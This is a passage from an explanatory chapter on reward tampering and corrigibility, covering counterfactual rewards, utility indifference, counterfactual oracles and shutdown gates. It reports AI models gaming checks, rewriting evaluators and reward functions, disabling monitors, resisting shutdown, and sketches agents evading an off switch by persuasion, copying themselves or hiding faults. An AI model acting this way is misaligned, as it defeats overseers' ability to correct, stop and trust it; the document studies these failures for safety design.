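A person's actual preferences can be riggable too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a recommender system that can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first conspiracy video at −100, but after he is converted he rates each further one at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, converting him is optimal over any horizon longer than two steps. If it instead uses only his initial preferences and he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for such cases and found that each either risks unwanted influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only optimal choice.

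### Changing the evidence instead of the event

So far the robot has changed the event itself, and the attendee really does get a wristband. But the robot would earn the same reward if a photograph of a wristband were taped over its camera, just as the coffee robot could earn reward by playing itself a recorded request.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between tampering that distorts the information going into the reward function and tampering that alters the function itself. They illustrate both with an agent that should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, stepping on certain tiles changes the reward function's value for each object, and the optimal agent makes rocks as valuable as diamonds and collects both. In another, a tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, and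 the optimal agent fills its view with fakes before walking to the goal area.

Everitt and colleagues look for such incentives by drawing a causal diagram. An agent can gain reward by tampering with a quantity only if a path of arrows leads from an action, through that quantity, to a reward. If there is no such path, the designer can rule out the incentive without any arithmetic. If there is a path, the incentive may still be absent. For example, an agent that already gets the maximum reward in every state gains nothing by tampering.

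The designer's definition of the indicator also affects whether the robot can fake the evidence. The attendee's age is unriggable, but suppose the designer defines the indicator as "the scanner read an adult's ID" and the robot carries a sample card for testing the scanner. The robot can scan that card to set the indicator to 1 for any attendee, so the implemented event is riggable. If the indicator is instead the probability that the attendee is old enough, given the whole history, scanning the robot's own card provides no evidence of the attendee's age, and the indicator for an attendee who looks too young stays at 1/3. This works only if the history records the robot's actions and the probability is calculated with a correct model of their effects. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true model, which a designer can rarely guarantee.

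A more general argument against rewarding observations concerns a capable, far-sighted agent that sees only part of the world and receives a Markov reward based only on its current observation. A black image could come from a dark room or a covered lens, and these call for different scores. Even a sensible score for every image wouldn't be enough, because the agent will look for the easiest way to produce the highest-scoring images. The designer therefore has to know which images the agent could produce and how, which is far harder than judging the images themselves.

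One reply is to reward the whole history, including the actions. Everitt and colleagues show that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a history-based reward can avoid tampering with the inputs by rewarding only histories in which the agent followed that policy. In the diamond example, the agent gets its reward if it steps up, steps right and stops. They concede that this is usually impractical, because a designer who knew the policy could program it directly. This approach also can't stop the agent from altering the reward function, because the original function can't penalise anything after the agent has replaced it.

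A second reply is that trained agents may not pursue reward at all. During training, reward strengthens whatever behaviour preceded it, so a model can consistently earn high reward without having any concept of reward, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. On this view, the arithmetic above identifies the best policy for a formula, but only experiments can show whether training produces that policy.

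### What trained agents have done

Experiments suggest that agents often do find conditions they can manipulate, at least in part. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) first prove that if some action always produces the maximum observed reward of 1, while honest work averages at most $r < 1$, then manipulation earns at least $1 - r$ more than honest work on average. They tested this by letting two small language models grade their own answers and using the grade as the reward. On summarisation, the reward of one model, Llama-3.1-8B, rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 with an external grader. Some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, since models also graded their summaries too highly, though by less, when the grade didn't affect the reward.

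Larger models have altered the scoring itself. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. In one task, o3 replaced the evaluator with a function that always reported success. In another, it redefined the equality test so that any comparison with the correct answer returned true. It cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks. Cheating was over 43 times more common on a set of research tasks, possibly because o3 could read the whole scoring function there, and it cheated in every run of one of those tasks. The tests gave no reward, so METR interprets the cheating as a habit that o3 learned in training.

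In an earlier experiment, researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game, and some of the models went on to rewrite their own reward function. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that this happened in under 1% of held-out tests and that the training series was artificial, but that further training didn't eliminate the behavior.

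Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, gave agents machine-learning tasks with the evaluation code in a folder the agents could edit. The agents tried to tamper with the code in half of all episodes, without being told to. This rate was the same for both language models and pools two agent designs, so it may reflect the designs more than the models. Both models were small by current standards.

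The closest parallel to the wristbands is in Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner's *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). In one of their eight settings, a customer-service model must give each customer a link to rate its work. They count it as gaming if the model leaves out the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones, which changes who rates it. In another setting, the model can reach its sales quota only by logging invalid sales, which changes the record. Every frontier model they tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. In all four pairs of models they compared from before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, the later model gamed more, by 32% to 170%. Explicit instructions not to exploit a particular loophole nearly eliminated the false sales but worked less well on coding tasks, and a designer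 can give such instructions only for loopholes already known.

A score can be untrustworthy even if the agent leaves the scoring code alone. *BenchShield* (2026) points out that a correct scoring function can give a misleading result if the agent has influenced its inputs, and that an agent can exploit a weak success criterion while respecting every access restriction.

Højmark and colleagues tested whether models act on what they believe about the reward. They trained one copy of an o3 training checkpoint on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task, and another copy on documents describing a grader that rewards honesty. The models then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise. A late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty.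 For an earlier checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model became more sensitive to the grader as training went on. The checkpoints had received no safety training, and doing what a grader rewards is milder than tampering with the grader. But the result weakens the second reply considerably, because these models took account of what earns reward.

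## Rewriting a condition so that manipulating it does not pay

If an agent acts to earn reward, the designer can try to change the formula so that manipulating a condition earns nothing. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe several ways to do this and test them on the concert robot, which so far earns the most reward by giving everyone a wristband.

### Policy counterfactual: what a default policy would have led to

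The policy counterfactual replaces a riggable event X with an event Y, "X would have happened if the agent had followed the default policy $\pi_0$". The designer picks $\pi_0$ in advance.

To calculate the indicator of Y, take each state $s$ in which the episode could have started, and find the probability that X happens if the agent follows $\pi_0$ from there:

$$I_X(\pi_0, s) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid s, \pi_0)\, I_X(h_n)$$

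Then average over the starting states, weighting each by its probability given the actual history $h$:

$$I_Y(h) = \sum_s P(s \mid h)\, I_X(\pi_0, s)$$

The reward is the usual compound reward with Y in place of X:

$$R = I_Y R_1 + (1 - I_Y) R_0$$

The agent can't rig Y. Its actions don't change $I_X(\pi_0, s)$, which concerns only the default policy, or the episode's starting state. The agent can learn about the starting state, but as with the attendee's age, its belief afterwards will on average equal its belief now. Y also meets the stricter standard of being uninfluenceable, because the agent can't control the starting state.

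At the concert, X is "the attendee has a wristband". Let the default policy be to ask everyone for ID. Under that policy exactly the people who are old enough get wristbands, so $I_Y$ is the probability that the attendee is old enough, and the bar reward becomes $I_d(2I_Y - 1)$. Adding the entrance reward $R_a$ gives these expected totals, assuming the robot makes the best choice at the bar:

| Attendee looks | Give a wristband | Refuse one | Ask for ID |
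|---|---|---|---|
| old enough | 0.333 | 0.327 | −0.333 |
| too young | −0.007 | 0 | −0.667 |

The robot therefore judges people's ages by their appearance at the entrance, and at the bar it serves those it believes are old enough. A wristband on somebody who looks too young no longer helps, because serving that person has an expected reward of about −1/3.

The result depends heavily on the default policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention two standard choices, an agent that does nothing and an agent that follows a script for finding out about X. Asking for ID is an example of such a script. Suppose the designer instead chose the agent that does nothing, so that the default robot refuses everyone a wristband and an attendee can get one only from a human check. Suppose also that a human has just checked someone and given them a wristband. If the designer's model treats the check as a chance event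 during the episode, $I_Y$ is 1/100, the chance that a check would also have happened under the default policy. If the model makes the check part of the starting state, $I_Y$ is 1. Every history has the same probability under both models, so no amount of experience can show which is right.

The policy counterfactual also takes control away from people. If a manager gives someone a wristband, the robot treats it only as evidence of age. The method is therefore unsuitable for a stop button or any other condition that people are meant to use to direct the agent.

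### Causal counterfactual: paying only in rare cases

The causal counterfactual leaves the real event X in control. It uses two rare events, $Y_1$, which guarantees X, and $Y_0$, which guarantees that X doesn't happen:

$$R = I_{Y_1} R_1 + I_{Y_0} R_0$$

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, a human decides whether to press a button, and X is the event that the button goes down. With a tiny probability, a hidden random process presses the button ($Y_1$) or blocks it ($Y_0$). The agent earns reward only in those cases, but it can't tell them from ordinary ones. If it sees that the button is down, it knows that $Y_0$ hasn't happened, so it can earn reward only if $Y_1$ has, and it pursues $R_1$. It has no reason to influence the human, because the human has no effect on the random process.

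The method has four requirements:

- Both $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ are unriggable.
- $Y_1$ happens only together with X, and $Y_0$ only without it, whatever the agent does.
- After every history, at least one of them is still possible. Otherwise the agent could learn that it has nothing left to earn.
- Given the history, $Y_1$ is independent of $R_1$, and $Y_0$ of $R_0$.

Once X is certain, $I_{Y_0}$ is 0 and the expected reward is the probability of $Y_1$ times the expected value of $R_1$. The agent can't change that probability, so it maximises $R_1$.

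The concert already has a suitable random process in the human check. Anyone whom a human checks ends up with a wristband if they are old enough and without one if they aren't. So let $Y_1$ be "checked and old enough" and $Y_0$ "checked and too young". The bar reward becomes

$$I_{Y_1} I_d - I_{Y_0} I_d$$

If the attendee looked old enough, has a wristband and caused no penalty, then $I_{Y_1} = 2/299$ and $I_{Y_0} = 0$. Serving is worth about 0.0067, so the robot serves.

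Suppose an attendee at the entrance looks too young. The probability that a human checks this person and finds them old enough is 1/300. In that case, the human leaves the wristband on if the robot gave one and adds one if the robot refused, so the robot can serve the drink either way. The expected reward at the bar is therefore 1/300 whatever the robot does at the entrance. Only $R_a$ affects the robot's choice, so it decides based on how old the attendee looks.

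Unlike the policy counterfactual, this reward makes the robot follow the actual wristband, even on somebody it thinks is too young. But the rewards at the bar are so small that a penalty of 0.01 per cup would stop the robot from serving almost anyone. Multiplying the bar reward by 100 fixes this without restoring the incentive to manipulate the condition, because the bar is then worth 1/3 after every entrance action.

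Armstrong and O'Rourke admit that the agent prepares for unlikely contingencies. Suppose the human is 99% certain to press the button, and $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ are equally likely. The agent can prepare for $R_1$, which gains 1 if the human presses the button, or for $R_0$, which gains 1.5 if the human doesn't. It should compare expected gains of 0.99 and 0.015. Instead it gives each case a weight of one half, compares 0.5 with 0.75, and prepares for $R_0$, even though the human will almost certainly press the button. The designer could fix this by making $Y_1$ ninety-nine times as likely as $Y_0$, but would have to know in advance what the human is likely to do.

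### Effective disbelief: acting as if an event could not happen

Sometimes a designer wants the agent to ignore a possibility altogether. For an event Z, some constant $c$ and an ordinary reward $R$, let

$$R' = c\, I_Z + (1 - I_Z) R$$

An agent that believed Z to be impossible would weight each full history by its probability given that Z doesn't happen. By Bayes' rule, this is

$$P(h_n \mid \pi, \text{not } Z) = \frac{P(h_n \mid \pi)\,(1 - I_Z(h_n))}{1 - P(Z \mid \pi)}$$

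Let $V_{\text{not } Z}(\pi)$ be the average of $R$ with these weights. The expected value of $R'$ is then

$$c\, P(Z \mid \pi) + (1 - P(Z \mid \pi))\, V_{\text{not } Z}(\pi)$$

If Z is unriggable, $P(Z \mid \pi)$ is the same for every policy. The left-hand term is then a constant, and the right-hand term is $V_{\text{not } Z}$ times a constant, so the agent chooses exactly the policies that a disbeliever would. The same holds after every later history, because an unriggable event stays unriggable.

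The proof requires Z to be unriggable at this step. Suppose Z is a shutdown, the agent earns 10 if it keeps running, and $c = 0$. The agent can then raise its expected reward from 5 to 9 by lowering the probability of a shutdown from 0.5 to 0.1. An agent that really disbelieved in the shutdown would see no benefit in this. If $c$ were 20, the agent would provoke the shutdown instead.

In the concert robot example, Z is "no human checks the ID" and $c = 0$. The reward is $R_a + R_d$ in episodes with a check and zero in the rest, so the robot acts as if humans checked everyone. It judges attendees by their looks because that would be the best policy if everyone were checked, although humans still check only one attendee in a hundred.

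The robot behaves well because it acts on what is in effect a false belief, and that belief can do harm elsewhere. The robot treats every wristband that no human has removed as proof of age. More generally, an agent whose rewards don't count if a coin lands heads will bet any amount on tails, at any odds. If Z does happen and the agent notices, it gets $c$ whatever it does, so it has no reason to prefer one action to another. A designer who uses effective disbelief for an emergency therefore needs another way to control the agent once the emergency begins.

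### The counterfactual oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies the same idea to oracles, AI systems that can act only by answering questions. An oracle rewarded for accurate predictions may choose a self-fulfilling answer or one that manipulates its readers.

Their counterfactual oracle scores only when nobody reads its answer. With a small probability, a random device hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later compares it with what happened. Call this an erasure, E. Otherwise the oracle gets zero, its episode ends, and only then do people read the answer. If $F$ is the quantity to predict and $o$ is the answer, the reward is

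$$R = I_E\, S(F, o)$$

This is effective disbelief with $c = 0$, where Z is "somebody reads the answer". $S$ is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the oracle gets the best expected score by giving its true expectation. One such rule is $S = -(F - o)^2$. Its expected value after an erasure is

$$-\text{Var}(F \mid E) - (o - \mathbb{E}[F \mid E])^2$$

When $E$ occurs, nobody sees the oracle's answer, so the oracle can't affect the variance. Its best answer is therefore $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the value it would expect $F$ to take if nobody read the answer. The oracle gets no reward for persuading readers to release it.

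In a small experiment, a neural network learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. Suppose a company would earn 6 if nobody read the prediction. The counterfactual oracle predicts 6, and once people read this, the profit is $4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8$. An oracle scored on published answers could predict 10.5 and be right, since $4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5$. The network's error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones, as intended.

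The design only allows questions whose answers the automatic system can score. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment after an erasure, even though nobody has read the prediction. The scoring system must also resist manipulation. Since squared-error scores are never above zero, an oracle that could influence the erasure device would prevent erasures.

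The method also requires that people not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. Otherwise, the first oracle might predict a world in which everyone reads the second oracle's answer. Asking several questions at once is fine, because their scores can be added inside the same erasure.

The drawback of erasures is that the oracle learns only from answers that nobody gets to use. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model that the oracle uses for planning. This avoids erasing real answers, but the model must accurately predict what happens when nobody reads an answer.

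### Corrective rewards: paying the difference at a switch

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at any hint of defection. A capable AI would respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. It would have no motive to do so if it were indifferent to being destroyed.

A fixed reward for shutting down won't produce this indifference. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proves that if the reward is too low, the agent will spend resources to stop its programmers from pressing the shutdown button. If the reward is too high, the agent will spend resources to get them to press it, perhaps by doing harm on purpose. Even a well-chosen value soon becomes wrong because the agent's prospects change. For example, after a stroke of luck the agent has more to lose from a shutdown,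 so the same reward may be too low.

A corrective reward adjusts to these changes. Suppose the agent should pursue $R$ until a switch and $R'$ afterwards. At the switch, after history $h$, it receives

$$C(h) = V^*(R, h) - V(R', \pi, h)$$

Here $V^*(R, h)$ is the most the agent could have expected from $R$ from then on, and $V(R', \pi, h)$ is what it expects from $R'$ under its own policy. The correction plus the expected future reward equals $V^*(R, h)$, as if the switch weren't going to happen. So before the switch, the agent does best by maximising $R$. After the switch, it already has the correction, so it maximises $R'$.

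For example, suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 1 for each minute it arrives before its deadline. With 30 minutes left, the customer changes the address from one 5 minutes away to one 12 minutes away. This lowers the reward for the delivery from 25 to 18, so the robot receives a correction of 7 and loses nothing from the change.

The correction also removes the robot's reason to prepare sensibly for a change of address. Suppose another route would leave the robot 6 minutes from both addresses, and the address has a one-half chance of changing. Without the correction, this route is worth 24 on average and the direct route is worth 21.5. With the correction, the direct route is worth 25 whether or not the address changes, so the robot takes it.

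At the concert, let the robot switch from $R_a$ to $R_d$ after the first turn. By then the entrance reward is already certain, at $-I_p - I_i$, and the bar is worth 1 if the attendee has a wristband and 0 otherwise. The correction is therefore

$$C = -I_p - I_i - I_w$$

When an attendee has a wristband, the robot starts at the bar with a reward of −1, plus any entrance penalty, and gets the 1 back by serving. Its total is always $R_a$, so it has no reason to hand out extra wristbands at the entrance. It hands them out based on how attendees look, then serves anyone who has one.

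Corrective rewards can also keep interruptions from distorting what an agent learns. Suppose people sometimes override a robot's actions. A method such as Sarsa, which updates each action's value using the next action taken, will learn to undervalue actions that tend to precede an override. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a fix by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong that adds a correction equal to the learning rate times the discount times the difference in value between the action the robot would have taken and the override. With a learning rate of 0.1, a discount of 0.9 and values of 5 and 2, the correction is 0.27. Q-learning, a similar method that always updates using the best next action, needs no correction.

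A short note by Armstrong, *Indifference utility functions*, writes the correction for a button with indicators. Let P be "somebody presses the button" and G "the change goes through". The agent's utility is

$$(1 - I_P I_G)\, u + I_P I_G\, (v + C), \qquad C = \mathbb{E}[u \mid P, \text{not } G] - \mathbb{E}[v \mid P, G]$$

The agent pursues $v$ if somebody presses the button and the change goes through, and $u$ otherwise. If continuing with $u$ after a failed press is worth 10 and switching to $v$ is worth 2, then $C = 10 - 2 = 8$. The designer leaves a small probability $\delta$ that a press has no effect, because $C$ would be undefined if presses never failed.

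### Why the switch may not survive

An agent with perfect corrections has no reason to keep the switch working. Suppose the concert robot, while still at the entrance, could break the drinks dispenser without any effort. The bar would then be worth 0 instead of 1 for an attendee with a wristband, but the correction would rise by 1 to compensate. The robot would therefore be indifferent to breaking the dispenser, and would do so if it saved any effort. In an extreme case described by Armstrong and O'Rourke, the agent would be willing to delete itself and hand over to another agent that pursues $R$ forever.

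Their remedy is to correct for slightly less than the whole difference:

$$C_\varepsilon(h) = V^*(R, h) - (1 - \varepsilon)\, V(R', \pi, h)$$

The agent's expected total at the switch is now $V^*(R, h) + \varepsilon V(R', \pi, h)$. Because success under $R'$ counts a little, the agent has a small reason to protect its ability to achieve it. But the same $\varepsilon$ gives it a small reason to manipulate. For an attendee who looks too young, the two main choices at the entrance are worth

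$$\text{give: } -\frac{2}{300} + \frac{298}{300}\varepsilon \qquad \text{refuse: } -\frac{1}{300} + \frac{1}{300}\varepsilon$$

When $\varepsilon$ is above $1/297$, about 0.0034, everyone gets a wristband again. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that a small enough $\varepsilon$ is safe for any two rewards, but that no single positive $\varepsilon$ is safe for all pairs.

Soares and colleagues give a more serious example of the same weakness. An agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines stop when someone presses the shutdown button, but this would take slightly longer. Suppose that with this feature the project is worth 99 and a shutdown is worth 0. Without it, the project is worth 100 and a shutdown is worth −1,000, because the machines keep running. A perfect correction cancels the −1,000, so the agent compares 99 with 100 and leaves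 the feature out. If the chance of a press is one in ten, the agent includes the feature only when $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.01. At the concert, a value that high would bring back the wristband problem.

Soares and colleagues see a conflict between two of their requirements. If the agent must act exactly like a maximiser of its normal goal until someone presses the button, it can't use any resources to prepare for the button press.

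### The improbability drive

The correction that Soares and colleagues analyse compares averages over all the outcomes of an action, so the agent's first action maximises its expected normal utility given that the shutdown button is not pressed. They show how this goes wrong with a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent for heads and 0 for tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 on average. But the agent can build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. If the button is not pressed, the coin must then have landed heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10.

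In Benja Fallenstein's version of the argument, the agent buys a lottery ticket and builds a device that shuts it down unless it wins. It then values this plan as if it were certain to win, however small the chance. The agent behaves as though it had an "infinite improbability drive" that could make any unlikely event happen, although the device does not change the odds of winning.

If the designer computes the correction from the actual history at the moment of the press, the agent gains nothing by building the arm. After tails, the normal goal is worth 0, so the press brings the agent's total to 0. Building the arm is then worth 5, the same as watching.

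Armstrong's version with the failed press also avoids the trick, as long as the agent can't influence whether a press goes through and the outcome is independent of everything else. After tails, a failed press would leave the agent with 0, so the correction also gives it 0. But Soares and colleagues object that the agent still acts on incorrect beliefs and will take bad gambles, because it behaves as if no press ever went through. For example, a bet might pay 10 if a press fails and lose 1 if it works. If presses fail with probability $\delta = 1/1000$, the bet loses about 0.99 on average once somebody presses the button. The agent values the bet at 10, so it will press the button itself to bring the bet into effect.

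### Wrong models and other agents

All these methods use probabilities or expected values, so errors in the world model can make them fail. With corrective rewards, the correction and the agent's plans should use the same model. Suppose the designer computes that continuing is worth 10, but the agent has found a better method and expects 15. A correction that brings its total to 10 leaves it 5 worse off after a press, so it has a reason to prevent the press. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend computing everything with the agent's own model, even where it is wrong. This keeps the agent indifferent but doesn't improve its other decisions.

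Correcting one agent's reward can also give another agent an incentive to interfere with it. *Indifference* (Armstrong, 2019) describes two self-driving cars that train for a race on a track with patches of ice. The real race will have no ice, so when a car skids, its controllers brake it remotely and correct its reward to keep it from learning to avoid ice. Each car then learns to force the other onto the ice. The victim doesn't resist, because it loses no reward, and the attacker wins.

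His solution is to correct every agent's reward whenever any agent's objective changes. Suppose Car 2 has a 40% chance of winning, but will certainly win if it forces Car 1 onto the ice. Doing so lowers Car 1's expected reward from 0.6 to 0, so the correction adds 0.6. Car 2's expected reward rises from 0.4 to 1, so the correction subtracts 0.6. With these corrections, neither car gains from an interruption.

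In a discussion with Armstrong, David Manheim objected that the designer must know a great deal about every agent to compute these corrections, and that a new agent could break the arrangement. He added that a designer who can compute another agent's reward may be able to hijack that agent. The solution is therefore more plausible when all the agents have the same owner than when agents with different owners interact.

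### Later methods

Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists three requirements for an agent that should change its goal when a button is pressed. The agent should keep the button and its own response to it working, even if it can modify itself, and it should neither prevent nor cause a press. Arbital calls this an open problem. Perfect corrective rewards don't meet the first requirement, which more recent proposals have focused on.

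Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, has the agent maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{do(no press)}] + \mathbb{E}[R_S \mid \text{do(press)}]$$

where $R_S$ rewards a proper shutdown. The "do" means that the calculation sets the button by hand and ignores whatever the agent could do to influence it. The agent has no reason to manipulate the button, but it does prepare for both cases. On the building site, including the shutdown feature is worth $99 + 0$ and leaving it out is worth $100 - 1000$, so the agent includes it. Because the weights on the two cases are fixed, it prepares just as much for an unlikely shutdown as for a likely one, which is also the flaw in the causal counterfactual.

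Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, compare this method, causal indifference, with ordinary utility indifference. They ask when each makes an agent obey a shutdown instruction, keep its overseer vigilant enough to give the instruction when necessary, and remain safe to switch off. Utility indifference requires, among other things, that the agent can still obey at the end, no matter what it did earlier. This fails if the agent has built helpers that ignore commands. Causal indifference requires only that some obedient policy exists. Both methods also assume that an indifferent agent leaves its overseer vigilant, and neither gives the agent a reason to keep people informed. For example, a robot that notices a gas leak has no motive to report it, even if knowing about the leak would lead people to shut the robot down.

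Carey and Everitt also propose writing obedience, vigilance and safety at shutdown into the problem as constraints. This works by definition, but vigilance and safety both refer to the human's true utility. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a designer who knew that utility could have the agent maximise it instead.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, takes a different route. The agent gets an explicit option to refuse any change to its goal, at no cost. The reward for each action is then what the agent predicts it would earn under its original goal if it refused changes, plus a small bonus $\delta$ if it in fact accepts them:

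$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q(s, a_0) + \delta\, I_{i=1}$$

Here $a_0$ is the action with refusal, $a_1$ is the same action with acceptance, and $Q$ is the expected total under the original goal. The agent receives this reward when it chooses the action, before carrying it out, and it ignores all later rewards. It therefore gains nothing by protecting its goal or by tampering with later evaluations.

In Hudson's main example, a robot must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and it can first make a detour to a button that disables such requests. With made-up values and $\delta = 0.1$:

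| Route | Original goal, refuse | Original goal, accept | Transformed, refuse | Transformed, accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 9 | 4.5 | 9 | 9.1 |
| Detour to the button | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.1 |

Under the original goal, the robot does best by going directly and refusing. If the designer only forbids refusal, the robot makes the detour. After the transformation, the robot does best by going directly and accepting.

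When Hudson trained agents in a small gridworld of this kind, the transformation usually produced the intended behaviour, while standard training, extra rewards for updates and compulsory acceptance almost never did. He also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. A monitor would shut them down if it saw them planning to do so. The models disabled the monitor 73% of the time when the prompt told them they could, but only 1% of the time when it described the transformed goal instead. Attempts to disguise their reasoning also fell, from about 17% to 0.1%. They still tried to exploit the tests about 92% of the time, because the transformation changes only how an agent responds to correction. The experiment changed the prompt without training the models, so it shows that they can follow such a goal when told to.

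The transformation also has gaps. An agent has no reason to avoid a way of blocking updates that doesn't lower its reward, so Hudson advises designers to make interference reduce the reward at least slightly. He adds a penalty to stop an agent from creating helpers that resist correction, but this requires a list of the actions that create them. In complex environments, a learned model has to predict $Q$.

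### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on whether people should be able to control the agent through the condition and whether the agent should prepare for a change.

| Purpose | Method | Reward | Requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let an event outside the agent's control set the goal | Compound reward | $I_X R_1 + (1 - I_X) R_0$ | X is unriggable | Invites manipulation if X turns out to be riggable |
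| Let the goal depend on what would have happened by default | Policy counterfactual | $I_Y R_1 + (1 - I_Y) R_0$ | A sensible default policy and a model of the starting state | People can't direct the agent by changing X |
| Let people's actual decision set the goal | Causal counterfactual | $I_{Y_1} R_1 + I_{Y_0} R_0$ | Rare unriggable events that guarantee X or its absence | Prepares for unlikely cases |
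| Make the agent ignore a possibility | Effective disbelief | $c\, I_Z + (1 - I_Z) R$ | Z is unriggable | Takes bad bets, and has no goal once it sees Z happen |
| Get predictions that don't try to influence their readers | Counterfactual oracle | $I_E\, S(F, o)$ | Random erasures and automatic scoring | Answers only questions that a machine can score |
| Change the goal partway, with no effect beforehand | Corrective reward | $R$, then $R' + C_\varepsilon$ | Value estimates for both goals, from the agent's own model | Little or no reason to keep the switch working |
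| Have the agent prepare for a shutdown without influencing it | Causal indifference | $R$ under do(no press) plus $R_S$ under do(press) | A causal model of the button and a definition of proper shutdown | No reason to keep people informed |
| Make an existing goal open to correction | Corrigibility transformation | $Q(s, a_0) + \delta\, I_{i=1}$ | A free option to refuse, and good predictions of $Q$ | No protection against cost-free ways of blocking updates |

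## A worked case: rewards that leave shutdown alone

Most of the methods above need an estimate of the reward the agent would have received, or a model of what would otherwise have happened. Two simpler designs use only the record of what the agent did. One cancels the reward if the agent ever disabled its off switch. The other gives less reward each time the agent repeats an episode length, so that the agent stops favouring any particular length.

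### Why a task reward favours staying on

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for finishing a job, and there is a 30% chance that somebody switches it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected reward is 0.7. If it disables the switch and takes a penalty of 0.05 for doing so, its expected reward is 0.95. The reward doesn't depend directly on the switch, but the robot can't finish the job while switched off.

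*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates a theorem by Elliott Thornley about any agent that meets six conditions, such as having transitive preferences. Such an agent will try to prevent anyone from pressing its off button if it prefers what it expects to happen when it keeps running, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after a shutdown.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) adds an argument about which of these is more likely. If a reward makes shutting down the best action, swapping the reward of the "off" state with that of a state the agent can keep returning to makes avoiding shutdown best, provided the agent discounts the future only slightly. So for every reward that favours shutdown, at least one favours staying on. Turning this into a prediction requires assuming that training is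 equally likely to produce any reward that fits the training data. Thorstad rejects this assumption because models generalise, so one that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake. He also argues that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would go badly, so an agent that cares what people want may prefer to stop when asked.

The experiments he reviews gave mixed results. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models from 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind then found that telling three leading models exactly how to comply eliminated the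 resistance, so unclear instructions probably caused some of it.

### A gate on the off switch

Let D be the event that the agent disabled its off switch, and let $R_0$ be a task reward that is always positive. The gate is

$$R = (1 - I_D)\, R_0$$

A version of this formula appears in *Does broad corrigibility imply VNM-incoherence?*, a discussion under Alexander Turner's post "Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent". Turner asks whether an agent can accept correction and still maximise an expected reward. In his toy environment, the agent ends up in one of three places, with its correction mechanism either working or disabled. If the reward depends only on the place, the agent accepts correction towards every place only if all three give the same reward. One commenter pointed out that this proof fails for rewards that score the whole trajectory, as the gate does.

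The participant who posted the gate called it "hacky", because it simply picks out the bad action and forbids it. The gate also lets manipulation tie for the highest reward in some cases. Suppose a person is about to correct the agent. The agent could instead manipulate the person into making the same correction one step earlier, then erase their memory of it. Both options lead to the same state with the switch intact, so they earn the same reward.

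In other cases manipulation is strictly better. Let $R_0$ be 1 if the robot's job gets done and 0.1 if it doesn't, minus the cost of any side project. With made-up numbers:

| What the robot does | $I_D$ | Chance of a shutdown | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 0 | 30% | 0.73 |
| Cuts the wire to the switch | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| Talks the operator out of pressing it, at a cost of 0.02 | 0 | 5% | 0.935 |
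| Starts a copy elsewhere that will finish the job, at a cost of 0.05 | 0 | 30% | 0.95 |
| Notices that the switch's battery is running out and doesn't report it | 0 | 0% | 1 |

The gate stops the robot from cutting the wire, but all three indirect methods still give the robot more reward than leaving the switch alone. The designer could add them to the event with the "or" formula, but the robot would then look for another method that the event doesn't include.

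The designer wants to reward the event "people could still have switched the agent off", but if nobody tried, the history doesn't show whether they could have. Another participant in the discussion complained that rewards on histories are too broad, since they can arbitrarily favour one action sequence over another with the same effects, and too narrow, since they can't refer to what would have happened. A designer can get around the second limit by computing the indicator from a causal model, as the policy counterfactual does, but then the quality of the reward depends on the quality of the model.

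### Paying less for repeated lengths

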